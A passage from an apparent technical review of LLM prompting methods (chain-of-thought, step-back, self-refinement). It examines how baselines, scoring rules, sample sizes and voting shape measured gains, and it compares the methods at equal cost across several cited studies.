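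Because w differs so much between models, the choice of baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models under both baselines to see which gained more from chain-of-thought. Switching baselines reversed the order for 20 percent of pairs on GSM8K, 21 percent on MATH-500 and 18 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. The result was similar for six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters, where the order reversed in 9 of 45 comparisons.

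Multiplying each model's forced-baseline gain by 1 − w reduced the number of reversed pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It did not help on HotpotQA, where correct answers are often long names, so a long answer is not a sign of reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added a median of only 0.7 points there, so small differences between the baselines were enough to reorder the models.

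Some general claims about prompting also depend on the baseline. Giving models five example questions with answers but no working lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning without being asked, cutting w from 44 to 4 percent.

### Which baseline to use

A developer should normally compare a prompt with whatever the product would do otherwise. If the product would otherwise ask for a short answer, the requested baseline is the relevant one, and it should use the product's exact wording. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about working, every model answered almost every GSM8K question at length. When they banned working "under any circumstances", the models still showed it a third of the time. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent across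 all six wordings.

The forced baseline is therefore easier to reproduce, and it comes closer to what the model can do without written steps. But starting the model's reply for it can also disrupt the reply. When Lei and colleagues did this with four models, accuracy on open-ended mathematics dropped from 83.8 to 32.8 percent. Much of that drop comes from the missing reasoning, since nearly all the earlier answers contained some. But some models also left the answer box empty, wrote their working inside it or corrected themselves afterwards, and the scoring counted only the first box. On yes-or-no questions, where the models had rarely written out their reasoning before, accuracy still fell by 9 points.

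Choosing the wrong baseline can lead a team to use chain-of-thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use chain-of-thought on only a third of its models. If the team will otherwise use requested answers but picks the models by their forced-baseline gains, it loses 13.2 points per chosen model on MATH-500 compared with the best possible choice. Applying the 1 − w correction first cuts the loss to 0.8 points, and on the mathematics tests 50 questions were enough to estimate w well. A team that doesn't know how it will deploy its models can run half of its trial under each baseline.

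### When the scoring rule creates the gain

Ariel and colleagues compared strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the required format, with content scoring, which also accepts a correct answer in the wrong format. The two methods can give very different scores. On GSM8K, one of their larger Qwen models left out the required box in 31,129 of 38,251 requested answers, and strict scoring accepts none of those. Under content scoring, switching baselines still reversed about a fifth of the pairs, so the main finding does not depend on strict scoring.

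Chain-of-thought prompting is especially prone to scoring errors because it changes the format of the output. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found such an error in their own code. Five small models scored 71 to 90 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 10 to 20 percent when prompted to reason first. The code checked for the correct letter at the start of the output or of its last line, and a chain of thought often puts it somewhere else. Rescoring the same outputs with a different rule restored most of the lost accuracy.

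Parsing errors can lower stronger models' scores too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics olympiad problems, a more forgiving parser raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Thirty-three teams tried chain-of-thought, but none of the top six kept it, partly because the extra text made answers harder to extract.

Scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2, a small Google model, the ARC-Challenge questions with 12 differently worded prompts. When they scored the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. On the MATH benchmark, rule-based scoring with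 a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results to a judge model.

Developers also have to decide how often a model must get a question right for it to count. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o each of 198 GPQA questions 100 times. Telling the model to use a fixed answer format raised the share of questions it got right every time by 8.6 percentage points, but raised the share it got right in most runs by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The first figure matters to developers who can't tolerate errors, and the second to those who plan to use majority voting.

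### Format repair that passes for self-correction

Self-refinement has a similar problem because the model states its answer more than once. If the program can read the second answer but not the first, measured accuracy goes up even when the answer has not changed.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy after revision into three parts:

total change = content change + answers recovered − answers lost.

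The content change is the number of wrong answers that revision corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, counting only questions where the program could read the answer both before and after revision. Recovered answers are right answers given after revision to questions where the program could not read the original answer. Lost answers are right original answers whose revised versions the program could not read.

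Qwen3.5-9B appeared to improve by 14.5 points when it revised its answers to 400 MMLU questions, a net gain of 58 correct answers. Only 3 of those 58 came from questions where the scoring program could read both the first and the revised answer. The program had failed to read about a fifth of the first answers, often because the model ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion.

The same fault can make revision look harmful. With prompts that tended to cut off the revised answer, revision lowered Qwen3.5-4B's GSM8K score by 6.8 points, nearly all of it from unreadable answers. After Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts and raised the token limits, revision raised the score by 1.0 point. The same changes turned Qwen3.5-2B's 5.3-point loss on MMLU into an 8.0-point gain.

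A model whose first answer was unreadable may still have changed its answer when asked again. To check, Chen and colleagues took the reasoning the models had written and forced a readable answer from it by allowing only valid answer tokens. The 9B model's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points. Across the eight tests with the most unreadable answers, the procedure removed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the total change and the content change. Some of the remaining gain may be real, or asking again may itself have helped. The 4B and 9B models showed small genuine improvements on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and the two smallest models often made their answers worse.

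These are mostly small models, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere. Developers should still count unreadable answers before and after revision, and try a cheaper fix before adding a refinement loop. For one set of Qwen3.5-4B's unreadable GSM8K answers, adding "Therefore, my final answer is" to the original response and letting the model continue gave the right answer 63.5 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for two rounds of revision.

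### How many questions are enough

Suppose a developer tests a new prompt on 200 questions. It fixes 12 answers that the old prompt got wrong and breaks 6 that the old prompt got right. The other 182 results are the same, so accuracy rises by (12 − 6)/200, or 3 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a way to work out how uncertain that figure is. Each question gets a difference of +1 if the new prompt repaired it, −1 if the new prompt broke it and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the square root of the variance of these differences divided by the number of questions:

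variance ≈ 18/200 − 0.03² ≈ 0.089

standard error ≈ √(0.089/200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

95 percent interval ≈ 3 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or roughly −1 to +7 points.

The true effect could be a small loss or a gain of 7 points. If the prompt made no difference on average, each of the 18 changed answers would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would turn up about 24 percent of the time.

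This calculation is a paired comparison because it uses both prompts' results on each question. If the developer knew only that accuracy rose from 70 to 73 percent and treated the two scores as results from separate tests, the interval would run from about −6 to +12 points. Pairing removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others for both prompts.

The 182 unchanged results say nothing about which prompt is better, a point that *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) turns into a rule for planning a test. The smallest gain that a test will detect 80 percent of the time is approximately

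2.8 × √(share of answers that change / number of questions).

If a prompt changes 9 percent of answers, a test with 200 questions can reliably detect a gain of about 6 points. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take nearly 800 questions. Miller's example, where the differences vary slightly more, requires 969. A prompt that changes fewer answers needs fewer questions to detect the same gain.

These formulas assume a reasonably large test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the usual formula gives a zero-width interval at 100 percent. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84 to 100 percent. For a small paired test, a developer can use the coin-toss calculation instead.

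Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. DROP has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Accounting for this tripled the standard error in one of Miller's examples.

### Repeated runs and several wordings

If the model samples its answers, some of the 12 repairs and 6 breaks could come from ordinary variation between runs. A developer can estimate how many by running the old prompt twice and comparing the results.

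Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated how large a difference between two models must be to be distinguished from noise on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. Comparing overall scores required a difference of about 11 points. Pairing the results by question reduced this to 8, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

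Repeating the same questions cannot replace adding more questions, though. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The developer should average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because treating the 1,980 answers as separate questions would make the result look far too certain. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since that changes the system under test.

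Results also vary with how a prompt is worded and arranged. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text in two tasks classifying short passages, all five models scored 6 to 47 points lower. The same change made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question." With the polite version, GPT-4o scored 61 points higher on one question and 63 points lower on another, but there was no clear difference overall. A developer who tries two wordings on a handful of examples may therefore choose one that is no better in general.

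Adding questions to a test shrinks the error bars, but the result may still hold for only one wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of wording and judge were 53 to 70 percent too small in the applications it examined. Ariel and colleagues avoided relying on one wording by averaging over 24 prompt templates. A developer who will deploy one fixed prompt can test that prompt alone, but a claim about chain-of-thought or step-back prompting in general requires testing several versions of each.

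### What to report

The baseline affects the measured cost as well as the gain. In the MATH-500 example, chain-of-thought takes 218 tokens, a requested answer 84 and a forced answer 12, so chain-of-thought adds 134 tokens to a requested answer but 206 to a forced one. If every question in the 200-question test took 134 extra tokens, the developer would pay for 26,800 tokens to get six more right answers, or about 4,500 tokens (9 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's output price) for each. A comparison at equal cost is needed to show whether another method would do more with the same tokens.

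A report of a gain should give readers enough detail to repeat these calculations:

- the model and version, its reasoning setting, the temperature and the full text of both prompts
- how the evaluator obtained the direct answers, and what share of them ran past 16 tokens
- the scoring rule, the token limit and the number of unreadable answers under each prompt
- the number of questions, how many answers the prompt repaired and broke, and the 95 percent interval for the paired difference
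- the number of runs per question and of wordings per prompt, with the spread between wordings
- the average number of model calls, input tokens and output tokens per question under each prompt, along with the price and the waiting time

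## The three methods compared at equal cost

The gains in the previous sections are hard to compare because researchers measured them on different models, against different baselines and with different amounts of computation. A fair test runs every method on the same model and questions, with the same amount of computation. For example, it compares a refinement loop that makes eleven calls with a vote over eleven chains of thought, rather than a single chain.

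### A first side-by-side test

Hu and colleagues ran all three methods on GPT-3.5 in 2024, as baselines for a system that designs scaffolds automatically. The model is long out of date, but the experiment tested the methods with the same code and questions. It used 800 questions each from DROP, MMLU and MGSM (a multilingual version of GSM8K), and 166 from GPQA. The model answered each of the GPQA questions five times. The table gives scores in percent with 95 percent intervals.

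| Method | Usual calls per question | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 64.2 ± 0.9 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 65.4 ± 3.3 | 29.2 ± 3.1 |
| Five chains, combined | 5 or 6 | 64.4 ± 0.8 | 28.2 ± 3.1 | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 30.5 ± 3.2 |
| Step-back | 2 | 60.4 ± 1.0 | 31.1 ± 3.2 | 65.1 ± 3.3 | 26.9 ± 3.0 |
| Self-refinement | 2 to 11 | 59.2 ± 0.9 | 27.5 ± 3.1 | 63.5 ± 3.4 | 31.6 ± 3.2 |

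Most of these differences are within the margin of error. If two scores have independent errors, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For step-back's 3.1-point lead over chain-of-thought on MGSM, that is √(3.1² + 3.2²) ≈ 4.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The same is true of every difference between chain-of-thought and the other two methods on MMLU and GPQA. On DROP, chain-of-thought beat step-back by 3.8 points and self-refinement by 5.0, both more than the margin of about 1.3.

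The margins of error on DROP look too small, though. MMLU had the same number of questions and similar scores, yet its margins are more than three times as wide. DROP gives partial credit, which reduces the variation between questions, but hardly enough to explain the difference. If DROP's margins were as wide as MMLU's, step-back's deficit on DROP would fall within the margin of error and self-refinement's would only just exceed it.

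The GPQA margins of error have a similar problem. They are about as narrow as 830 separate questions would give, but there were only 166 questions, each asked five times. Self-refinement's 4.7-point lead over step-back on GPQA slightly exceeds the published margins, but it is weak evidence of a real difference given the repeated questions.

Hu and colleagues also ran the methods on four sets of English arithmetic word problems. These were GSM8K, GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers), and two easier sets, SVAMP and ASDiv.

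| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 34.9 ± 3.2 | 15.0 ± 2.5 | 77.8 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.2 |
| Five chains, combined | 37.8 ± 3.4 | 15.5 ± 2.5 | 78.2 ± 2.8 | 89.0 ± 2.1 |
| Step-back | 31.5 ± 3.3 | 12.2 ± 2.3 | 76.1 ± 3.0 | 87.8 ± 2.3 |
| Self-refinement | 38.9 ± 3.4 | 15.1 ± 2.4 | 78.5 ± 2.8 | 89.2 ± 2.2 |

Step-back prompting came last on all four benchmarks, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that naming a principle does little to improve school arithmetic. On GSM8K it scored 7.4 points below self-refinement, a gap larger than the noise, but neither method differed clearly from chain-of-thought.

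Self-refinement never beat five combined chains by more than about a point on any of the eight benchmarks, and on DROP it scored 5.2 points lower. It may have used fewer calls than the five chains on questions where the critic approved the first answer, and up to twice as many on others. Combining five chains also helped little, improving on a single chain by at most 2.9 points, on GSM8K.

The low GSM8K scores are a reason to be cautious about the ranking. Huang and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 at 75.9 percent on that benchmark before any self-correction, more than twice the 34.9 percent here. Part of the gap may come from the scaffold, which required every reply to be a structured data object with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. The methods might have ranked differently under a scaffold that let the model write normally.

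### Self-refinement on grid puzzles

Hu and colleagues compared chain-of-thought and self-refinement, but not step-back, on ARC with four models. They used 60 puzzles with small grids from the easier public set and ran each method five times. The model had to write a program that turned each input grid into the right output grid. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Five chains, combined | Self-refinement | Self-refinement's lead over one chain (points) |
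|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.0 ± 2.7 | 8.0 ± 3.2 | 6.7 ± 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.3 ± 2.2 | 5.3 ± 2.5 | 6.3 ± 2.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 ± 4.4 | 19.7 ± 4.5 | 23.0 ± 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3 ± 5.0 | 26.3 ± 4.9 | 39.3 ± 5.5 | 14.0 |

Self-refinement's lead over the combined chains exceeds the published margins of error only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it is 13 points, or about eight of 60 puzzles. The true uncertainty is greater than those margins because they treat repeated runs as new puzzles. Still, extra calls alone don't explain a lead of that size on Sonnet.

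The cause depends on what feedback the self-refinement loop received. Each puzzle comes with solved examples, so a program can run the model's code on them and report which ones it gets wrong. Hu and colleagues' framework had a function for doing this. But the only self-refinement code in their paper is a general version that uses another model call for criticism, and they don't specify whether the ARC version also received the results of running the code.

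If self-refinement included feedback from running the code, the growing lead means that stronger models use external feedback better. Otherwise, Sonnet improved its programs by criticism alone, which would be a notable exception to the poor record of unaided self-refinement on problems with one right answer. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by running the code on the examples already provided.

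### Scaffolds designed by a model

The experiment was mainly meant to test whether a model could design a better method than any of these. In Hu and colleagues' system, Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o wrote a new scaffold as a short program and reviewed it twice. The system tested the program with GPT-3.5 on a small set of questions, then added it and its score to an archive that GPT-4o read before writing the next program. The archive began with the hand-designed methods. The search ran for 25 rounds on ARC and 30 on the other benchmarks.

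| Scaffold | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Automatically optimized prompt | 69.1 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
| Search from the hand-designed methods | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Search from an empty archive | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

The best hand-designed scaffold differed by benchmark. On DROP it assigned the model an expert role, and on MGSM it was a debate between several copies of the model. The search improved on these scaffolds by 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM. Its gains on MMLU and GPQA were 3.7 and 3.0 points, within the noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that a scaffold can prevent mistakes in reading and calculation but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

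The designs that scored highest on MGSM also worked on other arithmetic benchmarks. The best of them scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K, compared with 43.6 for debate, and 31.2 percent on GSM-Hard, compared with 18.0 for role assignment. The top three designs on MGSM scored 70.4 to 71.9 on DROP, ahead of every hand-designed method, but showed no clear advantage on MMLU or GPQA. The 69.5 percent on GSM8K is still below Huang and colleagues' figure for GPT-3.5, so some of the improvement from the search may have been recovered accuracy that the model had lost because of the required output format.

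The winning designs were mostly combinations of familiar methods. The best ARC scaffold for GPT-3.5 generated five programs and kept those that solved at least one example. It collected four critiques and made three revisions for each, then gave the best three programs to a final call. This took up to 41 calls per puzzle and raised GPT-3.5's score to 13.7 percent, from 6.0 percent with a single chain of thought. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same scaffold scored 38.7 percent, slightly below ordinary self-refinement at 39.3 percent. Another scaffold from the search reached 48.3 percent with Sonnet, so the best scaffold for GPT-3.5 was not the best for Sonnet.

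Each search cost about $300 in model calls, or $500 for ARC. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, asked how many questions a developer would have to answer before that investment paid off. They repeated the search on the same four question benchmarks with the same two kinds of model, three times each, and compared the cost per correct answer:

(design cost + questions × cost per question) / (questions × accuracy).

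As the number of questions grows, the design cost matters less and the expression approaches the cost per question divided by accuracy. A searched scaffold can therefore become cheaper per correct answer only if it raises accuracy by a larger proportion than running cost. The searched scaffolds became cheaper after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, but never did on MGSM or GPQA. On MGSM, the search raised accuracy by about a third, from 38.4 to 51.8 percent, so the scaffold's running cost must have risen by an even larger proportion.

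These break-even points came from a version of the search that built only on the seven hand-made designs, not on its own earlier ones. El and colleagues found that this version averaged 55.9 percent over the four benchmarks, against 52.2 percent for Hu and colleagues' original version, which used a growing archive of designs. The original version did not break even on any of the benchmarks. Choosing the best of many independent attempts may explain more of the success of automatic design than learning from one attempt to the next.

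Cost per correct answer is a narrow measure, however, suited to tasks where a program can detect and discard wrong answers at no further cost. If an undetected mistake costs a company $50, preventing one mistake in a hundred questions is worth 50 cents a question, far more than most scaffolds cost to run.

### Eight prompts at the same budget

Hu and colleagues let each method use as many calls as its design required. In *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same budget and compared the methods as that budget grew. They tested four small open models of up to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, GLM-4-9B and Phi-3.5-mini) and two inexpensive commercial ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from GSM8K, GSM-Hard, MATH-500 and the high-school biology, chemistry and physics parts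 of MMLU.

They compared eight prompting strategies. For five of them, the model answered each question N times and a program took a majority vote:

- a direct prompt, containing only the question
- chain-of-thought, with "Let's think step by step"
- step-back prompting
- least-to-most prompting, which solves a series of simpler subquestions first
- analogical prompting, which has the model recall and solve similar problems first

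The other three methods used more computation in different ways. Self-refinement ran for N rounds and returned its last answer. In the debate method, three copies of the model debated for N rounds. Tree of Thoughts explored N lines of reasoning and had the model choose the most promising one.

The direct prompt did not forbid the model from writing out its reasoning, so the experiment is a poor measure of what reasoning adds, though it is a good test of whether an elaborate prompt does better than a simple one.

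Liu and colleagues compared the strategies first at the same N and then at the same cost. They calculated cost from the providers' prices, which were four times as high for output tokens as for input tokens, and applied GPT-4o-mini's prices to the open models. In both comparisons, some of the elaborate prompts led at small budgets, but chain-of-thought had the best average over the six benchmarks on every model once the budget was large enough. About 80 percent of the results for individual models and benchmarks followed the same trend. In some of the exceptions, especially with the two commercial models, the direct prompt did best.

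Self-refinement did poorly even after several rounds, and it was more expensive at the same N. If every draft and critique is 200 tokens long and each revision prompt includes all the earlier ones, then over ten rounds the model writes 4,200 tokens, and the revision prompts alone contain 22,000 tokens of history. With input tokens priced at a quarter of output tokens, the history costs more than the new text, and together they cost nearly five times as much as ten 200-token chains of thought. Liu and colleagues limited the number of self-refinement rounds because of this cost and because other researchers had found that accuracy barely improved or even fell.

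They also did not test a vote over several refined answers, which Bilal and colleagues later tried, so we still don't know whether that combination would beat chain-of-thought at the same cost.

### Why a vote helps some questions and hurts others

Liu and colleagues explain the result by looking at one question at a time. Under a given prompt, the model has some probability of producing each possible answer. They call a question easy if the correct answer is more probable than any other, moderate if it ties for most probable, and hard if some wrong answer is more probable.

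With more samples, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer wins. Accuracy therefore rises toward 100 percent on an easy question, falls toward zero on a hard one, and approaches one divided by the number of tied answers on a moderate one. Whether a question is easy or hard in this sense depends on the model and the prompt as well as the question.

A prompt that is right more often on a single try can be right less often when a vote picks the most common answer among many samples. In one illustration, least-to-most prompting gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. Chain-of-thought gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, and its errors are spread over four wrong answers with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Least-to-most is more likely to be right on a single try, but a vote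 over 100 samples would be right only about one time in seven with least-to-most and more than four times in five with chain-of-thought.

Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy that unlimited voting would reach is simply the share of easy questions, plus the appropriate fraction of the moderate ones. Liu and colleagues estimated it for each model, averaged across the benchmarks:

| Model | Direct prompt (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Step-back (%) | Chain-of-thought's lead over step-back (points) |
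|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 70.2 | 71.3 | 68.0 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 80.1 | 83.1 | 81.9 | 1.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 81.4 | 79.3 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 0.5 |

Chain-of-thought has the highest accuracy in every row, but its leads are small. On the two commercial models, all three prompts score within about half a point of each other. That difference is too small to matter, so the practical reason to choose the simplest prompt for those models is its lower cost.

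### A worked example with three answers

How probability is spread across the wrong answers matters even when a question is easy under both prompts. Liu and colleagues describe a GSM8K question with three possible answers. Step-back prompting produces the correct answer with probability 0.64 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.01. Chain-of-thought produces the correct answer with probability 0.6 and each wrong one with probability 0.2.

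With three samples, the correct answer wins the vote if it comes up at least twice. If all three samples differ, the program picks one at random and is right a third of the time. Write p for the probability of the correct answer and q and r for those of the wrong ones. The vote is then right with probability

3p² − 2p³ + 2pqr.

The first two terms cover the outright wins and the last one covers the three-way ties. For step-back this gives 0.7045 + 0.0045 = 0.709, and for chain-of-thought 0.648 + 0.048 = 0.696.

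With five samples, the correct answer wins outright if it comes up at least three times. It can also tie at two votes each with one of the wrong answers, and the random choice then favors it half the time. The probability of being right is

(6p⁵ − 15p⁴ + 10p³) + 15p²qr(q + r).

| Samples | Step-back: right answer (%) | Chain-of-thought: right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
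| 5 | 75.7 | 76.9 |

With five samples, the correct answer is still more likely to win outright under step-back, at 74.9 percent compared with 68.3 under chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought overtakes step-back because ties add 8.6 points to its total and only 0.8 to step-back's. A two-two tie requires all three answers to appear, and the third almost never appears under step-back because nearly all of the errors are the same wrong answer.

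Chain-of-thought overtakes step-back prompting sooner when the two are compared at equal cost. If writing the principle makes a step-back sample two-thirds more expensive, three step-back samples cost as much as five chains of thought. Chain-of-thought then wins by 6 points, 76.9 percent to 70.9 percent, although it would lose narrowly if both prompts had three samples.

This single question was chosen to illustrate the effect. To see how common such cases are, Liu and colleagues derived a condition under which one prompt must eventually overtake another. It holds if, under the overtaking prompt, the correct answer has a larger lead over its closest rival and the vote counts vary less. On Qwen2.5-7B, 601 questions met the condition for chain-of-thought overtaking step-back, and 416 met it for the reverse. Step-back therefore had better long-run prospects on many questions, though on fewer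 than chain-of-thought did.

Liu and colleagues also measured how evenly the wrong answers from each prompt were spread. In most cases, those from chain-of-thought were spread most evenly. They suspect that a detailed prompt pushes the model into one approach to a problem, so its mistakes tend to agree. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### Predicting the best prompt for a larger vote

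A developer doesn't need to collect hundreds of answers per question to find out which prompt will win a large vote. A few dozen are enough to estimate the probabilities. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, q that of its closest rival and N the planned number of samples. Liu and colleagues calculate

z = (p − q) / √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / N]

and take the chance of a correct vote as the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They tried this with LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, estimating the probabilities from 40 samples per question. The predicted accuracy was within 1 percent of the real one from ten samples upward, and the method named the best prompt correctly at all 11 budgets they checked, from one sample to 1,000.

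For a single close question, the formula's result is too high because it treats the votes for the two answers as independent. A sample that votes for one answer can't vote for the other, so the gap between them varies more than the formula assumes. In the step-back example with five samples, the formula gives 83 percent, while the true figure is 75.7 percent. Replacing the expression inside the inner brackets with p + q − (p − q)² accounts for the dependence and gives 75 percent. The error probably mattered little on GSM8K because most questions there have a clear winner.

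The same test produced one of the exceptions to the general result. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B did best with least-to-most prompting at one sample, chain-of-thought at three to ten, and step-back at 20 or more. Anyone planning a large vote therefore has reason to compare the methods on their own questions instead of assuming that chain-of-thought will do best.

In principle, a program could do much better by choosing a prompt for each question and voting only when it would help. When Liu and colleagues used the answer key to make these choices, ten-sample accuracy for LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K rose from 86.0 to 97.4 percent, an upper bound that no available method comes close to. When the model had to make the choices itself, almost all of the gain disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B selected chain-of-thought for 99.7 percent of questions, and it classified most questions as easy, so it voted on nearly all of them.

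The six models are also all small or old by current standards, and none is a reasoning model. Liu and colleagues extended the tests to GPQA and AIME with similar findings, but the answers there are again single options or numbers, which a program can easily combine by voting. The experiment gives no reason to prefer chain-of-thought over a refinement loop for writing essays or code.

### Comparisons from 2026

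In *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems*, Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues (2026) compared chain-of-thought and self-refinement on Gemini 2.0 Flash. This model is newer than those in the two earlier experiments but well behind the best of 2026. They did not test step-back. Like Hu and colleagues, they used the prompting methods as baselines for their own scaffold, in which a model creates a team of specialists that keep notes on past problems. SciCode, the last benchmark in the table, contains programming problems from scientific research. All scores are percentages.

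| Method | MATH | HumanEval | MMLU | GPQA | SciCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.2 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 56.3 | 24.0 | 65.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74.5 | 90.4 | 88.2 | 58.2 | 24.3 | 67.1 |
| Chain-of-thought with voting | 75.1 | 91.2 | 88.8 | 57.1 | 25.2 | 67.5 |
| Self-refinement | 74.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 67.3 |
| Meta Agent Search | 74.5 | 82.9 | 90.0 | 58.2 | 24.8 | 66.1 |
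| Specialist team | 77.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 62.8 | 26.6 | 69.6 |

Self-refinement and chain-of-thought differ by less than a point on every benchmark. Self-refinement makes at least two calls per question, compared with one for a single chain, and improved the average score by 0.2 points. Voting gained 0.4 points over a single chain and must have used several times as much compute. Without margins of error, neither improvement can be distinguished from zero.

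Meta Agent Search averaged a point less than a single chain of thought, mostly because of a low score on HumanEval. In earlier tests on GPT-3.5, it had scored highest by wide margins. The difference suggests that an elaborate scaffold helps a better model less.

The specialist team did best overall. On GPQA, it answered 62.8 percent of the test questions correctly at a cost of 88 cents, compared with 57.1 percent for voting at 85 cents. Vu and colleagues had also spent $1.38 on creating and training the team. The team learned from practice questions, which the prompting methods did not use, so part of its advantage comes from extra information rather than better use of computation.

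In *Strategist*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave automatic design a harder test by comparing it with hand-designed methods at many cost levels. They ran 18 baselines, including chain-of-thought and self-refinement but again not step-back, on three small Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which gave 108 combinations for every benchmark. The combination that did best on a sample of training questions became the baseline to beat on the test questions. They measured cost by counting input and output tokens, giving more weight to those from larger models.

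Their own system had GPT-6 write scaffolds for the small models and store them in a library for use in later tasks. Over 30 benchmarks, its scaffolds averaged 74.7 percent and the selected baselines 74.0. The main benefit was a 39 percent lower cost. On benchmarks where the models were already near their best, such as GSM8K and MMLU, the scaffolds scored within 2 points of the baseline and cost 66 to 89 percent less. Some of the winning methods were simple baselines that the search had found to be as accurate as the expensive ones.

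The same experiment shows how a comparison can exaggerate the winner's lead. Lu and colleagues chose each final scaffold because it scored highest on a set of questions reserved for selection. The chosen scaffolds beat the baseline by 4.3 points on average on those questions, but by only 0.7 points on new test questions. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best one should expect its lead to shrink too, and needs new questions to measure how good it is.

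The scaffolds averaged 78.7 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 65.9 percent for Meta Agent Search, another automatic system. About two-thirds of that gap comes from two benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (85.0 against 34.5) and MuSiQue (42.0 against 8.5).

Lu and colleagues also ran their finished scaffolds on GPT-5 without changing them, and the scaffolds beat the baselines on seven of ten benchmarks. Part of that margin came from baselines failing on the new model. Self-refinement, for example, returned answers in the wrong format, so its low scores there are poor evidence of how well GPT-5 can revise its work.

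## Whether the gains carry over to new domains

Most of the experiments so far used arithmetic, science questions or short programs. A developer who wants a model to sort insurance claims or plan deliveries has to guess whether those results apply. A prompt transfers to a new domain if the same text also improves accuracy on a different kind of task. The gain is a better measure of transfer than accuracy itself, which varies with how hard the new task is.

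Some prompts are more specific to their original domain than others. "Let's think step by step" does not mention arithmetic, but a prompt containing eight solved word problems, a physics example with its law, or a request for feedback on slow code is written for a particular kind of task. Nearly all the research on transfer concerns chain-of-thought.

### Where chain-of-thought helps

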